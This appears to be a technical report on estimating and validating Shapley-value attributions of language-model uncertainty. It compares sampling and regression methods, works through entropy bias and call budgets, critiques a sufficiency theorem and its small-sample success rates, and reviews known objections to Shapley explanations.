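v(S) ≈ v(no players) + Σ b(i),

where the sum runs over the members of S. The equation has to be exact for the full set of players. Among the equations that meet this condition, the method picks the one with the smallest weighted squared error on the other coalitions. A coalition of size s has the weight 1 / [s(n − s) C(n, s)], where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. When the fit includes every coalition, the coefficients b(i) are exactly the Shapley values, even if the equation fits badly. For demonstrations A, B and C, the six coalitions between empty and full have equal weights, and the fit gives 0.70, 0.35 and −0.25, although the equation then predicts 0.70 bits for A alone instead of the true 0.8.

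KernelSHAP saves evaluations by fitting the equation to a sample of coalitions. Each evaluation helps estimate every player's share, whereas permutation sampling uses it to calculate the contributions of only two players. Leverage SHAP (2025) improves on KernelSHAP by sampling every coalition size equally often.

A linear equation has no terms for interactions, so with a small sample the interactions act like noise. OddSHAP, a method proposed by Fumagalli and colleagues, adds terms for the most important ones. It samples coalitions in complementary pairs and fits a set of decision trees to their values to find groups of players that interact strongly. It then runs the regression again with terms for those groups. It uses only groups with an odd number of players, because in its form of the equation, terms for even-sized groups are equal for a coalition and its complement and can't affect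 the shares. To avoid overfitting, it allows one term for every ten evaluations. With fewer than ten evaluations per player, it skips the regression and takes the shares directly from the trees.

### Truncation

Some methods save evaluations by skipping part of the game. A common one stops working through an order once v is close to its final value and gives the remaining players zero credit. This assumes that v would stay close to that value for the rest of the order.

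The example with demonstrations A, B and C shows how the assumption can fail. A alone lowers the entropy by 0.8 bits, as much as all three together, so every order that starts with A stops after one step. The estimate therefore misses the 0.3 bits that B would have removed and C would have put back. Averaged over all six orders, B gets 0.27 instead of 0.35 and C gets −0.17 instead of −0.25. Sampling more orders would not correct this error. The shortcut is safest when v rises steadily and then levels off, but answer entropy often doesn't change in this way.

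FFD-RD, one of the methods in Fumagalli and colleagues' tests, instead treats interactions among five or more players as zero. This made it one of the most accurate methods on models built from decision trees and one of the least accurate on neural networks, where such interactions are larger.

### Choosing coalitions adaptively

The methods so far fix their rule for drawing coalitions before evaluating any of them. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each coalition using the results from earlier ones. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts v for every coalition and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The model gives similar predictions to coalitions with similar members, and it learns from the results how much each player matters for similarity. The method then evaluates the coalition that should most reduce the uncertainty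 about all the Shapley values together, updates the model and repeats.

This should help most when a few players interact strongly and the rest matter little, because random sampling treats all coalitions of the same size alike. It is important to choose coalitions that improve the Shapley value estimates. When Rundel and colleagues instead chose the coalition with the most uncertain prediction, the results were often worse than with random choice.

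Tests of the method covered 15 tasks with 8 to 101 players and at most 512 evaluations. On most tasks it was more accurate than permutation sampling, KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP and Regression MSR (a tree-based method) at every budget. On the others, a competing method was more accurate only over a short range of budgets and by a small margin. Several tasks required retraining a model for each coalition, as tracing uncertainty to training examples does. None involved generated text, and the default version treats every evaluation as almost exact, so that setting would need to change to account for decoding noise.

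Choosing the next coalition also takes computation, which grows with the fourth power of the number of players and the cube of the number of evaluations so far. This added computation is small if each evaluation requires training a model, but not if it requires only one short model call.

### Accuracy at equal budgets

Fumagalli and colleagues compared 11 methods on eight games, with roughly 100 evaluations per player. Each value in the table is the mean squared error of permutation sampling divided by that of the method in that row. The error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled, so a value of 8 means that it would need about eight times as many evaluations to match the other method. A value below 1 means that permutation sampling was more accurate.

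| Method | Review text (14 players) | Image (16) | Cancer data (30) | Health data (79) | Crime data (101) | Average rank, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.62 |
| SVARM | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 6.75 |
| Leverage SHAP | 8.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.25 |
| Regression MSR | 20 | 12 | 0.4 | 15 | 4.8 | 2.62 |
| FFD-RD | 0.4 | 0.2 | 170 | n/a | n/a | 5.75 |
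| OddSHAP | 13 | 9.2 | 26 | 60 | 21 | 1.50 |

SVARM, from *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023), estimates the average value of coalitions with a player and the average value of coalitions without it, then subtracts the second from the first. Permutation sampling compares coalitions that differ by a single player, so the effects of the other players cancel. This may explain why it does better than SVARM in the larger games.

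The review-text game is the closest of the eight to a language-model prompt. Its players are 14 tokens of a film review, and v is the sentiment prediction of DistilBERT, a small language model. Leverage SHAP, Regression MSR and OddSHAP all did far better than permutation sampling on this game. But none of the games has decoding noise, so the results don't show how large the advantage would be for an entropy estimated from sampled answers.

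*Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless recommends plain sampling in most cases. It studies a variant in which some orders are more likely than others, and finds that regression usually improves accuracy but can take several times as long to run. These timings come from synthetic games that are fast to evaluate. In the paper's own application, which values 20 language models as members of an ensemble, each evaluation takes 320 model calls, so the regression's running time would matter much less. There, storing results and reusing orders across 19 versions of the analysis cut the number of distinct evaluations by a factor of 5.4.

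### Decoding noise

Evaluating every coalition eliminates sampling error, but the shares can still be noisy. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) values documents by having a model summarise each coalition of them, then using a second prompt to score the summary. The variance of a score is the variance from writing the summary plus the variance from scoring it, and the variance of each document's share includes a weighted sum of these score variances.

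The coalition weights are very uneven. With ten players, the value of player i alone has a weight of 1/10 in player i's share, but the value of a coalition of i and four others has a weight of only 1/1,260. If the analyst evaluates all 1,024 coalitions once each, and each evaluation has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits, each share has a standard deviation of 0.043 bits. Four coalitions account for 86% of the variance in player i's share: no players, i alone, everyone except i, and everyone.

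For all ten players, these are 22 different coalitions. Evaluating each of them ten times adds 198 evaluations and cuts the standard deviation to 0.020 bits. Repeating every coalition once would add 1,024 evaluations and cut it only to 0.030. *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects* (2018) derives how best to divide the repeats when the program stores every coalition's value. Each coalition size should get approximately the same total number of evaluations, so the smallest and largest coalitions, which are few, get many repeats each. *Improving Cooperative Game Theory-based Data Valuation via Data Utility Learning* (2021) similarly finds that accurate values help most for very small and very large coalitions.

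Storing results changes what the margin of error covers. If the program uses fresh outputs for each order, Hoeffding's inequality covers the noise in those outputs as well as the variation between orders. If it stores one noisy value per coalition and reuses it, the estimates converge to the Shapley values of the game defined by those stored values. *MeClear* (2026), which assigns values to the memories of language-model agents, explicitly holds the estimated value function fixed and bounds only the error from sampling orders.

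### Bias in entropy estimates

Averaging over many evaluations reduces noise but not bias. An entropy computed from a few answers is too low on average, because the sample is likely to miss some possible meanings. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, the true entropy is 1 bit, but ten samples give an average estimate of 0.92 bits. With ten equally likely answers, the true entropy is 3.32 bits, and the average estimate is 2.55 bits.

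The error is larger when entropy is high, so it does not cancel out of the marginal contributions as a constant error would. Suppose a demonstration narrows ten equally likely answers down to two. It removes 2.32 bits of entropy, but estimates from ten sampled answers each would show an average reduction of only 1.63 bits. Averaging more of these estimates would not correct the shortfall. Pooling 100 sampled answers before computing the entropy would help, since the average estimate for ten equally likely answers rises to about 3.26 bits.

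*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias with five language models on four sets of questions. It compared semantic entropy estimated from ten answers with a reference value based on 100 answers and the model's own probabilities. The paper's correction estimates how many meanings the sample has missed, partly from the number of meanings that appear only once. For example, if three of ten answers each have a meaning that no other answer shares, the chance that the next answer has a new meaning is about 30%. The correction reduced the mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Mistral 7B on biomedical questions, the error fell from 2.04 to 0.73, which is still considerable. *SENECA* (2026) proposes another correction for small samples.

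*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) instead keeps sampling answers until the entropy estimate is good enough. In Shapley value estimation, this could create a new difference between coalitions, because entropy estimates from fewer answers may be more biased.

### Splitting a fixed number of calls

An analyst with a limited number of model calls can evaluate more coalitions or evaluate each one more carefully. If a single call gives an unbiased value, more coalitions are always better for permutation sampling with fresh outputs. Let τ² be the variance of a player's true contributions across orders, σ² the variance of the noise in one call, and R the number of calls per evaluation. Each contribution is the difference between two evaluations, so the variance of the estimated share is

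(τ² + 2σ²/R) / M.

A budget of B calls allows M = B / (nR) orders, so the variance is n(Rτ² + 2σ²) / B. This is smallest when R = 1, because extra orders reduce both the noise and the sampling error, while extra calls per evaluation reduce only the noise. *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects* proves this result, and experiments in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) agree with it.

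The rule fails for entropy, because a single answer always has an entropy of zero. In an invented example, an analyst has 20,000 calls for 20 players. The true contributions vary across orders with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits, and an evaluation that samples R answers has a noise variance of 0.5/R. With K possible meanings, an entropy estimated from R answers is too low by about 0.72(K − 1)/R bits, so the estimate understates the contribution of a player that removes one possible meaning by about 0.72/R bits.

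| Calls per evaluation | Orders | Random error (bits) | Bias with entropy (bits) | Combined error with entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.033 | n/a | n/a |
| 5 | 200 | 0.038 | 0.144 | 0.149 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.084 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.064 |
| 40 | 25 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.070 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.007 | 0.100 |

For an unbiased value function, such as the rate of correct answers, one call per evaluation is best. For entropy, 20 answers per evaluation work best in this example. With only five, most of the error is bias, which a calculated margin of error would not include. With a good correction for the bias, it would be better to use fewer answers per evaluation and sample more orders.

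With few players, evaluating every coalition is better than sampling. In a test with ten inputs and 54,000 model runs, *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects* found that evaluating and storing all coalitions gave more accurate shares than sampling random orders.

### Choosing a method

An analyst can settle the main choices before the full run:

1. Count the players. If there are too many, consider larger units, such as sentences instead of tokens.
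2. Price one evaluation. Run a few coalitions several times to see how much v varies and, for entropy, how many answers it takes before the estimate stops rising. If each evaluation requires training, look for a cheaper substitute first. Tamine and colleagues, for instance, note that analysts can combine sampling with their method of reconstructing coalition scores from one model per data source.
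3. Multiply that price by 2ⁿ. If the total is affordable, evaluate every coalition, store the results, and spend any remaining calls on the smallest and largest coalitions.
4. Otherwise, sample. Adaptive choice suits a budget of up to a few hundred costly evaluations. With thousands of evaluations, Leverage SHAP or OddSHAP is likely to be more accurate than permutation sampling. Permutation sampling is still useful when a simple margin of error matters most.
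5. Set a stopping rule. Choose the margin from the decision at hand, such as the smallest difference between two shares that would change which demonstration to remove.

For example, with 12 demonstrations and 20 answers per entropy estimate, the exact calculation takes 81,920 calls, or 2.3 hours at ten calls per second. With 25 demonstrations, it would take about two years, while sampling 300 random orders would take just over four hours.

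For permutation sampling, the analyst can run the orders in batches and stop when the largest margin among the players is small enough. *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a similar estimator that stops once its accuracy score reaches a target. If the orders come in reversed pairs, the analyst should treat each pair's average as one observation when calculating the margin. Checking after every order gives many chances to stop on a lucky result, so it is safer to plan a few checks and divide δ among them. With four checks and an overall δ of 0.05, each check would use 0.0125. If the budget runs out first, the analyst can report the margin reached and avoid ranking players whose shares are too close to separate.

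## What the statistical guarantees do and do not cover

Suppose a sampled attribution gives one training example a share of 0.40 and another a share of 0.30. A developer might draw four conclusions, each of which needs a separate guarantee: that the shares divide the total fairly, that 0.40 is close to the exact value, that the first example matters more than the second, and that training on the top few examples would be enough for coverage.

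| Promise | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The axioms hold | Exact Shapley values | Whether v measures the right thing |
| Each estimate is near the exact value | Random orders and a known range for the contributions | Which of two close players has the larger share |
| The ranking is right | Gaps between shares that are large compared with the sampling error | Whether the top players are enough without the others |
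| The chosen subset suffices | A direct test of the subset, or an assumption about how its members work together | Whether other subsets would also suffice |

### Axioms and estimates

The axioms describe exact Shapley values. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) states them in their usual form, which requires them to hold for every possible value function. Estimates from sampled orders satisfy only some of the axioms. For example, if two training examples are duplicates and either is enough for coverage, each has an exact share of 0.5. With 256 random orders, the two estimates still sum to 1, as efficiency requires. Symmetry also requires them to be equal, but they rarely will be, because their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.06.

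*Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* relaxes the fairness axioms for estimated Shapley values. If a player's exact share is zero, its estimate must be within a fixed error of zero. If one player adds more than another to every coalition, its estimate may be lower than the other's by at most their combined errors. These conditions must all hold at once with a stated probability, so fairness depends on how accurate the estimates are.

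The margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality provides such a guarantee. Li and colleagues set δ, the probability of a miss, to 0.25. Their formula allows for errors in both directions, but they use only the lower bounds. A one-sided version would reduce the margin slightly, from 0.229 to 0.216 for 100 players and 256 orders.

### Certifying a ranking

With a margin of 0.23, two players' intervals overlap unless their estimates differ by more than 0.46. Methods designed to certify a ranking can do so with smaller gaps.

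In *SHAP@k*, Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023) look for the k features with the highest Shapley values. Their motivating example is a lender that has to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. They guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every selected feature's exact Shapley value is at least the kth-highest exact value minus a tolerance ε.

The algorithm splits the features into the current top k and the rest. It finds the feature in the top group whose confidence interval reaches lowest and the feature outside it whose interval reaches highest. It stops if these two intervals overlap by no more than ε. Otherwise, it samples more contributions for those two features only. It needed an average of 27,982 model evaluations to find the top four of 61 features in a German credit dataset, compared with 397,607 when sampling continued until every interval was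 narrow enough.

The guarantee doesn't cover the order within the top k. It is also useful only if the tolerance is small compared with the shares. Among 100 training examples with an average share of 0.01, the fourth-highest share could easily be below 0.05. A tolerance of 0.05 would then admit any example whose share is not negative. The stated probability is approximate because the intervals assume normally distributed estimates. The algorithm also checks for overlap after every new pair of estimates without widening the intervals to account for the repeated checks.

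Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, certify exact ranks without a tolerance. Their test calculates how likely the top player's lead would be, given that it ranked first, if its exact share were no higher than another player's. When the runner-up is the hardest player to rule out, a 5% error rate requires a lead of more than 1.96 times its standard error. The procedure then tests second place against every player below it, and continues down the ranking until a comparison fails. A related procedure certifies the top K as a set by comparing each member with each player outside it.

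The tests of both procedures used 30 inputs from each of five tabular datasets, with 50 repeats per input. The proportion of runs that certified something false never exceeded the chosen error rate. However, many rankings could not be certified. At the 5% level, over a quarter of inputs from the German credit data had no verifiable top feature.

The theory requires the estimates to be independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with known variances. They are independent if the analyst samples separate coalitions for each player, but not if all players share the same random orders. Suppose that adding a training example never removes coverage. Then exactly one example in each order raises v from 0 to 1, and no other example gets credit for that order. With 256 orders and estimates of 0.40 and 0.30, the lead of 0.10 would have a standard error of 0.042 if the estimates were independent,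 but accounting for the shared orders raises it to 0.052. The lead falls from 2.4 standard errors to 1.9, which is no longer enough to certify the ranking.

Goldwasser and Hooker found that correlated estimates from KernelSHAP did not push the error rate above its target, but they did not test a binary game like coverage. An analyst can allow for the correlation by subtracting one player's contribution from another's within each order and calculating the standard error from the spread of those differences. Correlation can also be useful. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) measures every player's contribution to the same random coalition, which takes n + 1 evaluations for n players. Errors that affect all players alike then cancel when the analyst compares the players.

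Sampling until the test passes would invalidate the test, so Goldwasser and Hooker offer two remedies. One is a stricter test that remains valid no matter when sampling stops, but on most datasets it failed to certify the order of the top five features within the budget. The other is to discard the samples for the two players in an unresolved comparison and draw new ones.

No amount of sampling can correctly rank two players with equal exact shares, such as duplicate training examples. For duplicates, a tolerance like the one in *SHAP@k* is more useful than an exact ranking because it accepts either one.

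### The sufficiency theorem

A correct ranking doesn't show that the top players are enough. Li and colleagues address this with a theorem about the examples their method selects. The lower bounds for these examples (estimated shares minus the margin of error) sum to at least 1 − α.

The theorem concerns a test question that the original model fails to cover. Let S be the selected examples. The loss is 1 if a model trained on S fails to cover the question and 0 if it succeeds. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sampled orders,

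expected loss ≤ α + ξ.

The number ξ comes from an assumption about removing players:

v(S) ≥ v(all players) − Σ φ(u) − ξ,

where the sum runs over the players outside S. In words, removing those players lowers the value by at most the sum of their shares plus some slack, ξ. The proof has five steps:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every player's exact share is at least as large as its lower bound.
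2. The lower bounds of the selected examples sum to at least 1 − α, so their exact shares do too.
3. By efficiency, the shares outside S sum to v(all players) − v(no players) minus the shares inside S. Putting this into the assumption gives v(S) ≥ v(no players) + (sum of the shares in S) − ξ.
4. The original model fails on this question, so v(no players) is 0. Therefore v(S) ≥ 1 − α − ξ.
5. The loss is 1 − v(S), so it is at most α + ξ. Averaging over test questions that the original model fails to cover gives the theorem.

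The same proof applies to reasoning steps, with a separate δ and ξ. With δ = 0.25 at each stage, both guarantees hold with probability at least 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%.

The proof relies heavily on its assumption, which step 3 restates as the claim that the selected examples are worth at least the sum of their shares, minus ξ. Sampling more orders helps establish that this sum is large, but gives no information about ξ. Li and colleagues do not estimate ξ or give a condition that would keep it small.

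For a single question, the bound is also informative only when α + ξ is below 1, because the loss can only be 0 or 1. In that case the loss must be 0, so the selected examples certainly produce coverage. With α = 0.5, this requires ξ to be below 0.5. Values of the bound between 0 and 1 would be meaningful if v were the probability of coverage over repeated runs, which would also suit a model that samples its output.

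### When equal shares hide different games

Two small games show why ξ can't be ignored. In the first, either of two training examples is enough for coverage, while in the second, coverage requires both.

| Examples present | v if either is enough | v if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With α = 0.5 and no sampling error, the rule requires a total of 0.5, so it selects one example in each game. In the game where either example is enough, the selected example produces coverage, and the assumption holds with ξ = 0. In the game where both are needed, coverage fails. The assumption then requires 0 ≥ 1 − 0.5 − ξ, so ξ must be at least 0.5. With ξ = 0.5, the theorem's bound is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which already holds for any loss that cannot exceed 1.

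The problem can be worse when shares are unequal. If coverage requires A and either B or C, A's share is 0.67 and the rule selects only A, which again does not achieve coverage. ξ must then be at least 0.67, which puts the bound at 1.17.

A smaller α makes the rule select more examples. If k examples are all needed, each has a share of 1/k, and the rule selects all of them only when α is less than 1/k. An α of 0.1 therefore works for up to nine such examples, but an α of 0.5 fails with two. In the paper, α is also the target failure rate of the uncertainty sets, so lowering it makes calibration harder. The proof would still work if the selection rule used a separate, smaller threshold.

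ξ can be zero if no player's contribution grows as the coalition grows. The selected players then contribute at least as much on their own as they do when others join before them, so v(S) is at least the sum of their shares. This condition is very restrictive because coverage is binary. If a pair of examples produces coverage and neither does so alone, each contributes 0 when it joins first and 1 when it joins second. The condition therefore holds only if every coalition that produces coverage contains an example that produces coverage by itself.

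Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. For any list of Shapley values and any two subsets, they construct two games with those values in which the subsets rank differently. Without further knowledge of the game, a test based only on Shapley values can therefore do no better than guessing which subset is worth more.

One of their examples has three clients who supply training data, with test questions drawn equally from three sources. If each client has data from a different source, any two clients together are worth 2/3. If clients 1 and 2 both have data from the same two sources and client 3 has data from the third, clients 1 and 2 are still worth 2/3 together, but clients 1 and 3 are worth 1. Each client's share is 1/3 in both cases.

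Selecting the players with the highest Shapley values works well in some games. Wang and colleagues prove that the k players with the highest shares form the best subset of size k if each player has a fixed weight and v depends only on the total weight and never falls as that total rises. In experiments with logistic regression, selecting by Shapley value was close to random selection on clean data but worked much better when many labels were wrong. Even the best subset of a given size may be too small, though. Both games in the table above meet the condition for the proof, since A and B can have equal weights and coverage can require either one or both of them.

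Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, come closer to the coverage problem. Their value function is 1 if the trained model gets one chosen example right and 0 otherwise. They assume that each training example is consistent, meaning it either never causes an error or never corrects one. They prove that, for random subsets of a given size, a threshold on the sum of the shares separates successes from failures with a bounded probability of error. In one calculation that selects 400 of 2,000 training examples, this probability is 0.0036.

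The right threshold depends on the game. For subsets of one example in the table, it can be 0.5 if either example is enough, but it must be higher if both are needed. Li and colleagues fix the threshold at 1 − α, whereas Tian and colleagues note that estimating it for one question would take many subsets that succeed and many that fail. Their result also applies to random subsets, not to subsets chosen for their high shares. Coverage involves new thresholds for every coalition, so an example could help one coalition and hurt another, which would break the consistency assumption.

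Once the method has selected a subset, testing it directly is simpler than bounding ξ. The analyst can train a model on the subset, calibrate it and check whether its uncertainty set covers the question. This takes one more coalition evaluation, or several if decoding noise makes the result vary, after an analysis that may have used thousands.

### Meeting the stopping rule

The reported shares are hard to reconcile with the selection rule if there were 100 players, because each selected example adds a margin of error to the required total. The table extends that calculation to other numbers of players, with α = 0.5, 256 orders and δ = 0.25. The last column gives the lowest share the top example could have, assuming the shares are nonnegative and sum to 1.

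| Players | Margin | Share needed by one example | Combined share needed by two | Lowest possible top share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 33,500 | 0.31 | 0.81 | Impossible | 0.81 |

With five or more players, the rule can select at most two examples, because three would need a combined share of more than 1.

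The reported top shares are averages. Individual runs can differ widely from them, but if every run has to meet a minimum, the average must meet it too. The 0.356 for R1-Onevision is below the minimum for every game in the table, and the 0.433 for LMM-R1 would meet the minimum only with about nine players or fewer. Li and colleagues don't state how many players these experiments had.

The reported figures are probably estimates rather than lower bounds. With six or more players, the lower bound for a randomly chosen player would be negative on average, but the reported averages for random players are positive.

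More orders would make the rule easier to meet. If the top two of 100 examples had shares of 0.43 and 0.30, selecting them would take about 1,000 orders. About 250 would be enough if adding an example could never remove coverage, but it can with recalibration.

### Valid thresholds and approximate training

The theorem also requires valid thresholds for every coalition, but a guarantee for one calibration doesn't extend to all of them. Each calibration may fail with probability up to ε, which is 0.2 in the experiments, and 256 orders of 100 players require 25,600 coalition evaluations.

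A stricter test that allows slightly fewer failures could provide that guarantee. With 1,500 calibration questions, α = 0.5 and 100 threshold settings, a setting for one model passes if it fails on about 690 questions or fewer. Dividing ε among all 25,600 evaluations lowers this limit to about 650. Some weak models would no longer pass, and v would be undefined for more coalitions.

None of the five steps in the proof requires the thresholds to be valid, however. The argument holds for any zeros and ones the procedure produces. Valid thresholds limit a model's average failure rate over new questions, and they do this for any model that passes calibration, including one trained on randomly chosen examples. They therefore can't show that the selected examples are special, which depends on whether the model covers the particular question that the original model got wrong.

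The theorem defines v(S) using a model trained on S, but the experiments use influence functions to approximate that training by updating the output layer. The margin of error and the sufficiency guarantee therefore apply to the approximate game. Because v is either 0 or 1, a small error in the parameters can flip a coalition's value. If the approximation gives the wrong value for 5% of the coalitions before a player joins and 5% after, the player's share can be off by as much as 0.10, and sampling more orders will not reduce this error.

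There are theoretical reasons to expect such errors. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard formula assumes the model has reached a true minimum of its training loss, which language models rarely do. The usual corrections make the formula computable but move its result away from the effect of removing an example and retraining. That effect also varies with the randomness of training, and measuring it for single examples can miss the combined effect of a group. A direct test of the selected subset would avoid these problems only if it used full training, not another approximate update.

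### Success rates from six to eight runs

Li and colleagues also test the guarantee empirically by comparing how often the selected examples or steps were sufficient with the required rate of 1 − δ = 0.75. The reported errors indicate roughly how many runs each test used. For a success rate p over n runs, the standard error calculated from the sample variance is √[p(1 − p)/(n − 1)]. A rate of 0.875 with an error of 0.125 fits seven successes in eight runs, and 0.750 with an error of 0.164 fits six in eight. A rate of 0.833 with an error of 0.167 fits five in six, although the paper describes eight trials.

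Standard errors are misleading for so few runs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests with known success rates and found that intervals based on standard errors were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. With very few runs, the interval can extend past 100%. It has zero width when every run succeeds, which is why the reported error for the success rate of 1.000 is zero.

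Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Clopper–Pearson intervals guarantee at least the stated coverage but are usually wider than necessary. The table gives 95% intervals of both types for the reported results. The second row shows two possibilities because the number of runs is unknown.

| Players and model | Reported rate | Likely count | Wilson interval | Clopper–Pearson interval |
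|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, LMM-R1 | 0.833 ± 0.167 | 5 of 6 | 44% to 97% | 36% to 99.6% |
| Examples, R1-Onevision | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 6 of 6 or 8 of 8 | 61% or 68% to 100% | 54% or 63% to 100% |
| Steps, LMM-R1 | 0.875 ± 0.125 | 7 of 8 | 53% to 98% | 47% to 99.7% |
| Steps, R1-Onevision | 0.750 ± 0.164 | 6 of 8 | 41% to 93% | 35% to 97% |

Every interval includes rates below 75%, so none of the results confirms the required level. Six successes in eight runs would happen about 11% of the time if the true rate were 50%. Pooling all four rows, with eight runs for the perfect score, gives 26 successes in 30 and a Wilson interval from 70% to 95%. If the true rate were 87.5%, a single experiment would need about 48 runs to put the lower limit above 75%.

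The method succeeded in six of eight runs, and random selection in none of eight. If the two were equally good, this split would have a probability of about 0.3%, so the runs are enough to show an advantage over random selection. This supports the practical claim that the method finds useful examples and steps, subject to the earlier concern that screening the groups favours the method.

The success rates cannot confirm or refute the theorem, because the experiments do not measure ξ. A success rate far below 75% would be consistent with the theorem if ξ were 0.5 or more.

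## Testing whether an attribution is right about the model

An exact Shapley value correctly divides the value function the analyst chose, but it can still mislead someone who wants to know something else about the model. Critics have shown this mostly with ordinary prediction models, where the players are input features. Some of their objections also apply when the model's uncertainty is being attributed, and a user can test for these problems.

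### Absent features and averages

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that both usual ways of filling in an absent feature cause problems. If the new values fit the known features, a feature the model ignores can get a share because it is correlated with one the model uses. If the new values ignore those correlations, the model has to process inputs that never occur. For example, when one column is always the product of two others, changing it alone creates an impossible row. The model never learned what to predict for such rows, but its predictions for them affect the shares.

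Unnatural inputs, such as a chain of reasoning with a step deleted, can also distort shares of uncertainty. Regenerating the step gives more natural text, but it changes the game and therefore what the shares mean.

Kumar and colleagues also show that copying one feature changes the shares of the others. In the pen example, restating step 1 raises the share of step 3 from 0.7 to 0.8 bits, although the restatement adds no information. Adding up the shares of repeated steps therefore corrects most, but not all, of the effect of repetition.

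Their objection to averaging applies no matter what quantity is being divided into shares. People who ask for an explanation usually have one comparison in mind, whereas a Shapley value averages over many. Suppose a beetle grows long wings only in warm conditions, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, this has the same structure as the glove game, so warmth gets 0.67 and each mutation gets 0.17. The ranking is sensible, but you can't tell from the shares that warmth was necessary and that neither mutation was.

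Averaging can also hide differences in the size of feature values. If a model multiplies two independent features that each average zero, the features always get equal shares of the product. With values of 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each gets 0.5. The equal split is reasonable, since neither feature changes the expected product without the other, but it doesn't tell a user which one to change. The two cities in the Birmingham question have equal shares of the uncertainty for the same reason.

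### Irrelevant features with large shares

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical test of relevance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction. The paper shows that an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, and that a relevant feature can have a value of zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute Shapley value is irrelevant.

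In an invented example, an alarm sounds if the system is armed and at least one of three doors is open. The system is armed, all the doors are closed, and the alarm is silent. The closed doors guarantee silence on their own, so whether the system is armed is irrelevant. The table assumes that each of the four conditions is independently true half the time.

| Player | Share of the probability of an alarm | Share of the entropy (bits) |
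|---|---|---|
| System armed | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| Each closed door | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Sum | −0.44 | −0.99 |

When v is the probability of an alarm, the irrelevant feature has the largest share because knowing that the system is armed makes an alarm more likely as long as the state of some door is unknown. The share is correct for that game, but it doesn't show what guaranteed the silence. When v is entropy, the doors get larger shares, as expected, but the irrelevant feature still gets credit for reducing uncertainty.

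The objection doesn't apply to coverage if adding a training example can never remove coverage. In that case, every example in a minimal set that produces coverage has a positive share, because adding it to the rest of the set produces coverage. An example in no such set has a share of zero, because adding it never changes coverage. But with recalibration for each coalition, adding an example can remove coverage, so the objection applies.

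### Different models with the same shares

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a share can predict how the model would respond to a change in its input. Kumar and colleagues give an example with one feature, x, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The first model predicts 2 − (x − 1)². At x = 1 its prediction is 2 and its average prediction is 0, so the share of x is 2. A second model, which predicts 2x, has the same prediction, average and share at x = 1. Raising x slightly from 1 would raise the second model's prediction but lower the first one's.

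The share depends on the average over all inputs, so models that behave identically near x = 1 can have any share, depending on their predictions elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this holds for any attribution method that satisfies efficiency and, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, bases each feature's share only on that feature's function. If the class of possible models is rich enough, no rule based on the shares alone is guaranteed to beat a coin toss at telling one local behaviour from another.

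Their experiments used neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. The tasks were to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP performed close to chance in almost every test. Simpler methods that examine only the area around the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

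The theorem requires features with more than a few possible values, so it does not directly cover players that are either present or absent, but a similar problem arises for them. Tian and colleagues describe a family of three-player games in which every share is zero, whatever the pairs are worth. For example, suppose demonstrations A and B each raise the entropy by 0.6 bits alone but lower it by 0.6 bits together, and every other combination of A, B and a third demonstration, C, leaves it unchanged. All three shares are zero, even though removing C from the full prompt would lower the entropy by 0.6 bits.

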